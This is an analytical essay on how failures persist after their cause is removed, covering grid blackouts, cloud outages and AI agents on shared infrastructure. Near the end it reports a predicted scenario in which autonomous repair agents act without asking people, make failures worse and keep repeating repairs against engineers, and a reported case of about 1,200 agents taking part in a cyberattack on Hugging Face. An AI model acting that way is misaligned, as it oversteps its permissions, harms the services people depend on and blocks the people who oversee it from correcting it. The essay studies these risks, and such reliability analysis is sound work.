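With α = 1 and R = 10, about 10% of the nodes are normally damaged. The networks recover from a shock if it leaves less than 73% of the nodes damaged. Above 73%, damage accumulates faster than crews can repair it until nothing works, and even much faster repair would not help. This permanent failure no longer occurs at α = 0.9, and the hysteresis also disappears at α = 0.73.

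Whether real repair produces hysteresis thus depends on whether α is close to 1. The observed curve supports a high value, but in Houston repairs near flooded roads slowed without stopping, and crews fixed 60% of the outages there within ten hours. The model also leaves out help from other regions, whose crews bring their own vehicles, fuel and radios and so depend less on the damaged networks.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

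On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the current association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. The causes again lay within the power grid. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), three groups of mostly solar and wind generators, which had been producing 355, 727 and 928 MW, disconnected within 20 seconds, starting at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected, isolating the peninsula.

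These generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. Some had been holding it down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering net energy. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators. Automatic equipment cut demand, as in Italy, but this is designed for power shortages and could not stop the voltage from rising.

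This is positive feedback, as in the percolation models, but it occurred within a single network, and loss of communications was not among the main causes. More automatic control might have helped. Operators connected the grid's reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 they had connected about 58% of the reactor capacity, and there was no time to connect the rest. The power-flow model of Korkali and colleagues could not have reproduced this blackout, because its equations assume that voltages stay at their normal level.

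#### Starting a grid that is switched off

A large power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any, and it normally takes this from the grid. After a total blackout, operators rely on black-start stations, often hydroelectric plants, which can start without the grid. These correspond to the source nodes of the viability model. They send power along lines to other stations, forming small islands. Operators then reconnect demand in steps, keeping it in balance with supply, and join the islands once their frequencies and voltages match.

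The other way to restart is from a neighbouring grid that is still working. Spain used both methods. On the day of the blackout, ENTSO-E's *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025) credited hydroelectric plants and the connections with France and Morocco for the first progress. The following times, in Spanish local time, come from ENTSO-E (2025) and the trade magazine Modern Power Systems:

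| Time | Time since the collapse | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | first line from France has power again |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | connection with Morocco has power again |
| about 13:30 | 1 hour | several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun a black start |
| 16:11 | 3 h 38 min | first Portuguese black-start plant succeeds |
| 17:26 | 4 h 53 min | second Portuguese black-start plant succeeds |
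| 18:36 | 6 h 3 min | first line between Spain and Portugal has power again |
| 00:22 | 11 h 49 min | Portuguese transmission grid complete |
| about 04:00 | 15 h 30 min | Spanish transmission grid complete |

Both Portuguese plants had failed in earlier attempts. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, some black-start units failed during the restoration. Restoring power to customers can also take longer than restoring the transmission grid, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* reports that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours.

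Demand also makes a restart harder. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times. After a long outage, most of them need to run at once, so a district initially draws more power than it did before the blackout. Engineers call this cold load pickup. An island with enough generation to keep a district running may have too little to reconnect it, in which case operators have to reconnect smaller areas or wait for more generation.

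### Hysteresis or slow work?

Both blackouts meet one condition for hysteresis, which is that the same grid can be in either of two states depending on its history. Most of the power stations and lines were intact after the collapse, but they supplied almost none of the customers they had been supplying a few minutes earlier. The cause also resembles the one in the viability model, because stations that had been powering each other's pumps and controls could not restart without outside electricity.

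The Italian restoration shows how much the starting points matter. When a thermal power station loses the grid, it can try to keep running at low output, powering only its own equipment, so that it is ready to supply others. In 2003, 31 units tried this and only eight succeeded. UCTE concludes that the blackout might have been shorter if more of them had succeeded or more units had managed a black start. Power also spread back into Italy from the working European grid. Nearly all of northern Italy had power before 08:00, the rest of the mainland by 17:00 and Sicily at 21:40. Sicily's operators tried several times to restart the island on its own but failed, and then brought in power from the mainland.

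The evidence that real networks restart suddenly at a threshold, as in the viability model, is much weaker. Italy had reconnected 50% of its demand after six and a half hours, 70% after ten hours and 99% after fifteen. This recovery was fairly steady, but it does not rule out a threshold, because operators reconnect demand in small steps to avoid sudden changes.

The collapses also do not match the viability model, in which a system fails after losing many links. Italy's grid collapsed after losing its connections with its neighbours, and Spain's after a rise in voltage, while nearly all of their internal links were intact. Crews had little to repair, so we learn almost nothing about these events by comparing the repairs with the last small loss.

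The failed starts in Sicily and Portugal are evidence of hysteresis, because they show that intact equipment could remain off despite attempts to restart it. The length of a restoration does not measure hysteresis. In Italy, operators carried out more than 3,600 switching operations on the transmission grid, which would take time even if every station started at the first attempt. The grids therefore seem to have shown real dependence on their past state, which operators overcame through a long series of controlled steps. Nobody has measured how much support a national grid needs before it can restart.

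Regular tests could provide some of that information. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the lessons of the Iberian investigation include mandatory black-start tests every three years and after major changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. Such tests would show how many of the supposed starting points work and how much demand each can carry, both of which are assumed in the viability model.

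## Cloud outages that continue after their cause is removed

A large computing service can also stay overloaded after engineers repair the brief fault that overloaded it, because its own failures keep creating extra work. Bronson and colleagues called this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Here "metastable" describes the failed state, whereas in the lattice models of Berezin and colleagues it described the working state.

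Engineers knew about metastable failures before they had that name. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) lists older terms such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". Brooker (2021) welcomed the work by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about similar problems.

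### A trigger and a loop

A metastable failure needs a trigger and a sustaining loop. The trigger either adds load, as when many users arrive at once, or removes capacity, as when servers fail. The loop keeps the service overloaded after the trigger is gone.

Retries create the most common loop. A program that gets no answer within a set time usually sends its request again. This helps if the first message got lost, but during an overload it adds to the load. The servers also spend time on requests whose senders have already given up, so they complete less useful work as more requests arrive.

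Huang and colleagues call a service vulnerable if it runs well but a temporary overload could push it into the failed state. Operators accept this risk because spare capacity is expensive. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 a second if a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

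### A service with 1,000 requests a second

Suppose a service completes every attempt as long as no more than 1,000 arrive each second. Above that level, it wastes so much effort on expired requests that it completes only 300 useful ones a second. Users send L new requests a second, and their software tries each request up to three times.

If a share f of the attempts fails, the number of attempts per second is

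A = L(1 + f + f²),

because every request is tried once, a share f of them a second time and a share f² a third time. During an overload, 300 attempts succeed, so

f = 1 − 300/A.

A working service fails when L exceeds 1,000. To find where a failed service recovers, set A to 1,000, the point at which the overload ends. Then f is 0.7, the sum in brackets is 2.19, and L is 1,000/2.19, or 457. Between 457 and 1,000 new requests a second, the service can be either working or failed:

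| New requests per second | Served if the service was working | Served if it had failed | Attempts per second if it had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 900 | 300 | 2,373 |
| 700 | 700 | 300 | 1,763 |
| 500 | 500 | 300 | 1,140 |
| 450 | 450 | 450 (recovers) | 450 |

Suppose the service normally receives 900 requests a second, and a fault takes a fifth of its servers offline for a few minutes. Capacity drops below demand, and retries build up. When the servers return, they receive well over 2,000 attempts a second, and two thirds of the users' requests still fail. Engineers have to turn away about half of the normal load before the service recovers. They can then readmit everyone, and the service again handles 900 requests a second.

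Engineers can also restore the service without turning anyone away by switching off retries completely, which reduces attempts to 900. If they only add servers, they need almost twice the original number.

The gap between the thresholds requires both retries and a loss of useful capacity. The same calculation gives these recovery thresholds for other assumptions:

| Attempts allowed per request | Useful capacity stays at 1,000 | Falls to 600 | Falls to 300 |
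|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no retries) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 714 | 588 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 641 | 457 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 606 | 361 |
| no limit | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |

In the first row and the first column of numbers, the service recovers at the same load at which it failed, so there is no hysteresis. A real service loses capacity gradually rather than in one step, and its queues take time to empty.

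Huang and colleagues derive a load below which a metastable failure cannot occur. They divide the normal capacity by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load and by the largest factor by which it can reduce capacity. In the example, this gives 1,000/(3 × 3.33), or 100 requests a second. The rule is cautious because it assumes that both effects reach their maximum together. In their survey, one database cluster that ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered by itself after a severe overload.

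### Experiments with real software

To test retries, Huang and colleagues ran the database MongoDB on three servers with about 6,200 requests a second. The client software waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. They then briefly cut the processing power of the main server:

| Cut in processing power | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovers |
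| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovers |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | stays down |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovers |

In the third case, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second and successful requests fell to about 600. The database had still not recovered when the run ended, several minutes after its full processing power returned. One extra second made the difference because it gave retries time to build up. Only one run is presented for each setting, so the exact boundary may vary. The last row shows that a less loaded database avoids the failure, but the load at which a failed database would recover was not measured.

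Loops other than retries can also sustain an outage. During a load test at Twitter, long queues of requests filled the servers' memory, and the software spent more time clearing memory it no longer needed. That slowed the requests and lengthened the queues further. Operators reduced the load to more than 20% below its level before the peak, which the service had handled well, but the share of successful requests kept falling, and the service recovered only after they restarted it.

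Huang and colleagues also reproduced the cache failure. When the cache loses its contents, the database slows down and its answers arrive too late, so the application stores nothing new in the cache. At low request rates, the system recovered even after losing the whole cache, while at higher rates a partial loss was enough to keep it down. They counted a failure as metastable if it lasted an hour, but expected that a cache would usually refill eventually, so a metastable failure may be very long rather than permanent.

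*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. These predictions are useful because finding the recovery threshold by experiment would mean causing an outage.

### The same two thresholds without a giant component

The basic percolation model collapses abruptly but has no hysteresis, so the closer comparison is with the viability model of Min and Goh. Here it has two networks and 4% source nodes:

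| | Viability model | Overloaded service |
|---|---|---|
| Changing condition | links per node | new requests per second |
| Working state | most nodes support one another | requests succeed at the first attempt |
| Failed state | little works apart from the sources | servers are busy, but most attempts fail |
| Why the failed state lasts | nodes lack working neighbours | failed requests return as retries |
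| Collapse threshold | 2.35 links | 1,000 requests |
| Restart threshold | 2.88 links | 457 requests |
| Cheap way to restart | temporary sources | fewer requests or no retries |

Connectivity helps a network, so a collapsed network restarts only at a higher connectivity than the level at which it failed. Because load harms a service, the service has to drop to a lower load than the one that made it fail before it can restart.

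The mechanisms differ, though. In the service example, the feedback loop runs through load and doesn't depend on how the servers are connected, so even a single server could fail this way. Most users can get no answer even when every machine and cable is intact and a giant component contains them all. Measuring connectivity would not reveal the failure or how close the service was to it.

The superconducting grids are a better physical analogy. Failed requests in a service create load that makes other requests fail, much as failed segments in a grid heat one another. Reducing the load restores the service, as reducing the current restores the grids. Neither feedback requires a second network. A cache and its database are more like interdependent networks, because the cache refills from the database and the database relies on a full cache to keep its load down.

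### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 metastable failures, and added the one at Twitter. The 22 cases come from 11 organisations and include at least four of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported cases, and outages most often lasted four to ten hours. Almost half of the cases had more than one trigger.

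Engineers reduced the load in more than half of the cases. But Huang and colleagues counted load reduction as one of the signs of a metastable failure, so the figure partly reflects how they selected the cases. They marked some cases as only plausible because the reports lacked detail. The survey shows that such failures occur at many large providers, but it doesn't show what share of all outages they account for.

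### AWS, October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted many services. The messenger Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

The first fault affected DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services use. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. One program regularly writes plans for these addresses, and three independent copies of another program apply them. AWS installed several copies to make the system more resilient, but the fault arose from an interaction between two of them. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new plan with a much older one just as another copy was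 deleting outdated plans. The deletion removed every address for the database, and the automation could not repair the damage.

The database became unreachable at 11:48 PM. Engineers restored its addresses at 2:25 AM, but EC2, the service that starts new virtual servers, did not recover at the same time. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout.

EC2's management system holds a time-limited lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. Renewal requires the database, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours while it was down. A physical server without a valid lease cannot accept new virtual servers. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each one added more work to the queue. The system made no progress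 even though the original fault was gone, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 AM they began to limit incoming work and restart selected management machines. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish before they expired. By 5:28 AM every physical server had a lease again, three hours after the repair of the database. But because of the limits, many customers who wanted new virtual servers now received an error message. Engineers began to relax the limits only at 11:23 AM.

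This stage closely fits the definition of a metastable failure. AWS's account confirms the loop but gives no restart threshold, because it does not report how far engineers had to reduce the load.

Later problems had other causes. Network settings for new virtual servers had built up in what looks like an ordinary backlog, which took until 10:36 AM to clear. Because the settings arrived late, automatic health checks alternately failed and passed for equipment that was working. The changing results overloaded the checking system, which then took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 AM. The disruption lasted about 14.5 hours, and the original DNS fault accounted for just over 2.5 of them.

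AWS plans to limit incoming work based on queue length, test the recovery of the EC2 management system, and restrict how much capacity failed health checks can remove.

### Microsoft, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's final incident report.

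Microsoft had introduced the underlying defect in July, when it updated the gateway servers through which users reach Exchange Online and other services. Under heavy load, the new code made many processes wait for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), quoting the preliminary report, says Microsoft had tested the update only on older, weaker hardware, where the problem was less likely to occur. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

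According to Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions together exposed the defect: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from the communication service Teams to the same gateways, and peak traffic in North America. Without the defect, the gateways would have handled all three. The final report attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report had mentioned an unrelated issue on the previous day.

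Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was missing, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic. When servers stopped responding, automatic systems redirected their users to healthy servers, which then failed too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If the same traffic had been spread evenly over the remaining fifth, each server would have had to carry five times its usual share. Separations between regions should have contained the failure, but another fault made them ineffective.

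This is a cascade through redistributed load, like the failure of the power lines into Italy in 2003. Each server failure harmed the remaining servers by increasing their load, although the servers did not depend on one another to work.

According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), restarting servers did not help at first because waiting traffic overloaded each one as soon as it came back. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes did not help either, because the faulty change was so old. Engineers began restoring the earlier code at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and brought servers back in batches, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe. Grid operators likewise reconnect customers in steps after a blackout.

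The outage is a less clear example of metastable failure than the one at AWS. By 07:20 UTC, business hours in North America had long ended, so the failure had outlasted one of its triggers, and waiting traffic helped to sustain it. But the defect was still there, and the gateways recovered only as engineers removed it, so it is unclear whether they would have stayed down without it.

### When repair tools need the system that is down

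Circular dependence can also make a failure outlast its cause, when the tools for repairing a system run on that system or on something else that needs it. During the AWS outage, engineers had identified the DNS fault by 12:38 AM. By 1:15 AM they had given some internal services temporary access to the database, which repaired "key internal tooling" and allowed the recovery to continue. They restored the full set of addresses more than an hour later.

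Automatic repair can also prolong an outage after its original cause is removed. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large sets of data, replaces a machine when its login credentials expire. During the outage, credentials expired because the service could not refresh them. The software then tried to replace the machines, but EC2 could not start new ones. The affected groups of machines were stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main disruption had ended.

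Customers had trouble reporting problems too. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information returned invalid responses, so the centre blocked legitimate users.

Unlike an overload, a circular dependence can persist without any load. If a repair tool needs a database, and the database needs that tool to start, turning users away does not help. Sites X and Y in the viability model are deadlocked in the same way. The remedy in both cases is a starting point that does not depend on the failed system. AWS's temporary connection provided one, much as temporary source nodes do in the model.

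Some circular dependences slow repair without blocking it completely. Huang and colleagues describe a database in which engineers were restarting the servers one by one. Each restarted server had to copy missed updates from the others, which were already overloaded from covering for it. Repair was possible in principle, but the overload that made it necessary also slowed it down. Danziger and Barabási's model of repair crews and flooded roads has the same feature.

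### Six outages in six days

Microsoft's outage was the first of several in quick succession. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, lists those from 12 to 17 November with their stated causes:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | software defect from July |
| 13 November | Workday (business software) | unintended connection between backup systems and live databases |
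| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | overloaded routers |
| 16 November | United Airlines | unspecified technology problem |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | internal update |

None of these accounts describes a failure that spread from one organisation to another. The closest case is the trouble customers of other banks had with payments involving Chase. A cluster of outages is therefore not in itself evidence of a cascade between interdependent networks.

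Experts interviewed in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) doubted that the outages were connected. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb attributed them to cascading failures, which have happened for decades. Some people, including the US Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing to the outages, but Fong-Jones saw no link to code written or released with AI. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received nearly six million reports from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but it recorded only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

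AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. AI models are finding many more software vulnerabilities, so companies must install more fixes with less time to test each one. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks and blamed a large increase in patching. That explanation only partly fits Microsoft's outage. The July update was a fix, but Microsoft released it gradually over several weeks, and the tests missed the defect because they used the wrong hardware.

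## Do AI agents on shared infrastructure inherit this structure?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. Many agents use models that run in the data centres of a few companies, so they stop working when those models become unavailable. But in the percolation models, an abrupt collapse requires failures to pass in both directions between networks, and hysteresis requires a further mechanism that keeps a failed system down. Outages in 2026 show that agents depend on infrastructure, but the evidence that infrastructure depends on agents is much weaker and consists mostly of argument.

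### When only the agents depend

Suppose that the infrastructure and the agents are two random networks with the same mean degree k. Each agent runs on one randomly chosen infrastructure node, its host, and also needs links to other agents. The infrastructure needs nothing from the agents. If a share p of its nodes survives the initial damage, its working part S_I follows the equation for a single network:

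S_I = p(1 − e^(−kS_I)).

A share S_I of the agents still has a working host. Since hosts and agents are matched at random, the working part of the agents' network is

S_G = S_I(1 − e^(−kS_G)).

Neither equation contains the squared term that causes the jump in the basic model, so both working parts shrink smoothly. The agents' part reaches zero when S_I falls to 1/k, which happens at

p = e/((e − 1)k) = 1.582/k.

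For k = 4, the equations give:

| Infrastructure nodes removed | Infrastructure working | Agents working if only they depend | Each network working if both depend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 72% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 47% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 45% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| 60.5% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

One-way dependence makes the agents' network fail earlier, after the loss of 60.5% of the infrastructure instead of 75%. It also makes the decline steeper. Near the end, the network loses about 3% of its agents for each further 1% of infrastructure nodes removed. But the decline has no jump, and if crews restore the nodes, both networks grow back along the same curves.

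Real agents don't each have a separate, randomly chosen host. If they all use one provider, its outage stops them all at once, which looks abrupt to users. This is a common-mode failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a supplier. No failure spreads from one agent to another, and the agents can work again when the provider recovers.

Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, show in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) why adding more agents does not reduce the risk that they all fail together. If each of 10,000 agents fails independently 1% of the time, the share that is down at any moment stays close to 1%, and it would vary even less in a larger fleet. But if all the agents use the same model, a fault in that model can stop all of them, however many there are. The result is mathematical, and the numbers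 in the paper are illustrative.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at the same time. According to Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The incident records show that the problems overlapped without starting together (times in UTC):

| Service | Problems began | Service restored |
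|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:26 | 16:16 |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | about 13:30 | 17:07 |
| ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 16:55 |

The times for Claude come from Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's status updates, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). OpenAI's end time comes from Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's updates, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), and its start time comes from eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Grok's start time is an estimate based on the 3 hours and 37 minutes that eWeek gives for the outage, and it assumes that Grok was the last of the three to recover.

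Claude and Grok compete for users but share computing facilities. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX leased the data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month after struggling to connect it to SpaceX's other sites. After Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, SpaceXAI apologised for the outage's effect on Grok and other "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). The most likely cause of both failures is therefore a fault at a shared facility.

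ChatGPT fits this explanation less well. Its problems began more than an hour later, and an OpenAI spokesperson blamed a routing error. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the providers had identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of a shared dependency that outsiders could not see. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Google also rents computing power from SpaceX. Some users of Google's chatbot Gemini reported problems, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage when eWeek published its report.

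The records contain no sign of a failure that sustained itself. Anthropic announced a fix at 16:06, and the errors ended ten minutes later. OpenAI declared its incident resolved about an hour after applying a remedy. It also warned that some remote Codex users might have to pair their mobile devices again. That is a small example of a repaired system not returning to its earlier state unaided, but it isn't a second stable state.

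### How much would the infrastructure have to need its agents?

A jump becomes possible once failures also pass from agents to infrastructure. The model of partial dependence gives a threshold for this. If every agent depends on the infrastructure, an abrupt collapse appears when more than 20.8% of infrastructure nodes depend on an agent. The figure assumes that agents need one another and that each runs on the node it operates. Other assumptions give very different thresholds for k = 4:

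| What an agent needs | Where it runs | Share of infrastructure nodes that must depend on an agent before a jump appears |
|---|---|---|
| its host and links to other agents | on the node it operates | 20.8% |
| only its host | on the node it operates | no share is enough |
| only its host | on another node, chosen at random | 66.7% |

When an agent needs only the node it operates, the two fail together and nothing else follows. When it runs somewhere else, the failure of its host also stops the node it operates. If a share q of the infrastructure nodes depends on such agents, the working part of the infrastructure is

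S = p(1 − e^(−kS))(1 − q + qS).

The last factor is the probability that a node either has no such agent or has one whose host works. Expanding the right-hand side for small S shows that a jump appears when q exceeds k/(k + 2). At q = 80%, which is past this point, losing 3.7% of the nodes destroys the infrastructure, although 45% of the nodes were still working just before the collapse.

These thresholds apply only if a node stops as soon as its agent does. An agent that responds to alarms does not create such a strict dependency, because its server keeps running when the agent is down, and the loss of the agent matters only when something else breaks.

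### Agents that repair their own infrastructure

Companies that run online services usually have engineers on call to respond when an alarm goes off. The software developer Boris Tane argues that AI agents can now do most of this work. Tane proposes that agents respond first, investigate the alarm, fix what they can, and call a person only for a new problem, with the evidence already collected.

Tane, who founded a company based on this idea, expects that most teams will not adopt it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that some will and thinks their agents will often succeed. But the agents can only make repairs if they are allowed to act without asking a person first. Hochstein predicts that they will eventually meet a complex failure they cannot handle and will make it worse by trying to fix it. Engineers would then join late, face both the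 original fault and the effects of the attempted repairs, and might have to fight agents that kept trying the same repairs.

Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but ordinary automation has already prolonged outages in a similar way. On 23 July 2026, routine maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers mistakenly removed network routes, according to OpenAI (2026). Services first recovered after about three and a half hours. The provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then blocked traffic in additional regions, and full recovery took another three hours. In another incident that month, OpenAI engineers restored service by undoing a faulty update, but a bug in the deployment system led to a second disruption. In March, an internal scheduler ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once, which for about 30 minutes reduced the capacity available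 to run models, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI attributes none of these incidents to AI agents.

Agents on call affect how fast infrastructure recovers, so Danziger and Barabási's model of mutual repair is a better guide than strict dependency links. R is again the normal repair rate divided by the rate of new damage, and α now measures how much repair depends on the agents. If each agent needs only its own host, the share that works is 1 − f, where f is the damaged share of the infrastructure, and the equation becomes

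f = 1/(1 + R(1 − αf)).

If people can do a third of the repairs without agents, α is two thirds. For α below 1, this equation has only one solution, so there is no jump and no hysteresis. The original model could have two stable states because repair depended on the largest connected cluster. If agents don't need one another, even a small group of them can gradually restore the rest, provided R is above 1. But if α = 1 and every agent is down, none is left to begin repairs, so people have to restart the system.

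Hochstein's scenario corresponds to α above 1, where agents help while damage is limited but break more than they repair once the damaged share exceeds 1/α. With α = 1.5 and R = 10, about 11% of the infrastructure is normally damaged. If a shock damages more than 63% of it, the damage grows until nothing works. Engineers would have to switch off the agents before they could repair the system. The value 1.5 is invented for illustration, but the calculation shows that harmful repairs can create two stable states even if agents have no links to one another.

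### Load that agents create

Agents can also harm infrastructure by retrying requests when it is already overloaded. They may be especially prone to this because one task can require many requests to a model.

Suppose that a task takes 20 successful requests in a row and that each request fails with the same probability:

| Requests that fail | Average requests per task if the agent repeats only the failed step | Average requests per task if the agent starts the task again |
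|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 22 | 72 |
| 20% | 25 | 429 |

After a failure, an agent that saves its progress adds little load, but one that restarts the whole task can multiply the load many times. Developers can prevent this by saving completed steps and limiting retries. The table assumes that failures are independent and that agents never give up, so it shows how much the design matters, not how real agents behave.

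Repeated requests to a shared system can affect agents that depend on it. On 2 June 2026, a configuration change caused one of OpenAI's internal services to connect repeatedly to a shared system, using up capacity that other products needed (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, and Codex requests received an error message that normally means a customer has sent too many requests. Engineers fixed the problem by disabling the change and redirecting traffic. The repeated connections came from ordinary software, and OpenAI does not report that agents added to them.

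Agents would most plausibly contribute to hysteresis by adding load, because retries have already sustained long cloud outages. To measure the agents' contribution, a provider would have to separate their retries from new requests during an outage.

### AI data centres and the power grid

AI data centres depend on the power grid, which does not normally depend on any particular customer. The dependence would become mutual if AI systems in those data centres controlled the grid, or if sudden changes in the data centres' demand disturbed it.

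*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI system into 11 layers, from hardware and electricity at the bottom to cooperation among agents at the top, and argues that faults pass both up and down. In this account, a brief loss of power can interrupt data and reset agents, while poor reasoning by agents can put stress on the infrastructure below. The paper gives examples from several industries but does not measure how often faults spread this way.

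*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, explores a grid in which AI agents trade electricity. One danger is herding, in which many agents respond to the market in the same way and make it unstable. The study identifies possible risks from constructed scenarios, not from observations of a real grid.

Data centres can also create a physical feedback loop without any AI control. A large one can draw hundreds of megawatts. If a voltage dip makes it switch to its own batteries and generators, the grid loses that demand within moments, and voltage and frequency tend to rise. Several large data centres reacting to the same disturbance could add to a voltage loop like the one in Spain in 2025.

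Backup power stops a grid failure from reaching the agents, but the switch to backup disturbs the grid. Data centres could also help the grid by reducing their demand gradually during a shortage. Whether they make a collapse more likely depends on their size relative to the local grid and how they respond to a disturbance, so it cannot be inferred from their electricity use alone.

### Backup providers and people

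An agent that can switch to another provider no longer depends strictly on the first, which has the same effect as lowering the coupling strength q. People who can do the work without agents are more like the source nodes of the viability model, because they can restart a system in which no agent works.

A second provider helps much less if it shares a supplier with the first. Suppose two providers are each down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about half a minute a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. On 3 September, a company that used Grok as its backup for Claude had no working alternative for most of the outage.

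*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, says that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. It warns of correlated losses, where many policyholders could suffer damage at the same time. It advises insurers to exclude risks of this kind that they cannot yet cover, such as losses caused by the failure of an AI model provider. The 80% figure doesn't show how many customers have a contract with a second provider, or whether their agents work equally well with its model.

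Backups can also create a new path for failure. Suppose three providers serve equal shares of the market, one fails, and its customers split evenly between the other two. Each remaining provider must then carry 50% more work, which it can do only if it normally uses no more than two thirds of its capacity. Otherwise it may fail too. Redirected users overloaded Microsoft's remaining email gateways in this way in November 2026. ChatGPT's problems on 3 September began after those of Claude and Grok, but OpenAI attributed them to a routing error, which does not suggest overload from customers who had switched.

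People are a useful backup only if they have the skills and access to take over. As with source nodes in the viability model, a shortage of these people may not be visible in normal operation, so a company could lose its ability to work without agents and notice only during an outage. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. That is a warning sign, but the survey result is about governance, not whether staff can do the work by hand. Regular exercises with the agents switched off would measure that ability directly.

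### Do agents need to be connected to one another?

An agent that writes a report or corrects a program needs a model, some tools and the relevant data. Unlike a node in the percolation models, it usually does not need a path to most other agents. If a team's coordinating agent fails, that team may stop, but other teams can continue. Agents do sometimes form large networks. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and took part in a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face. This case does not show that agents need a large network to work.

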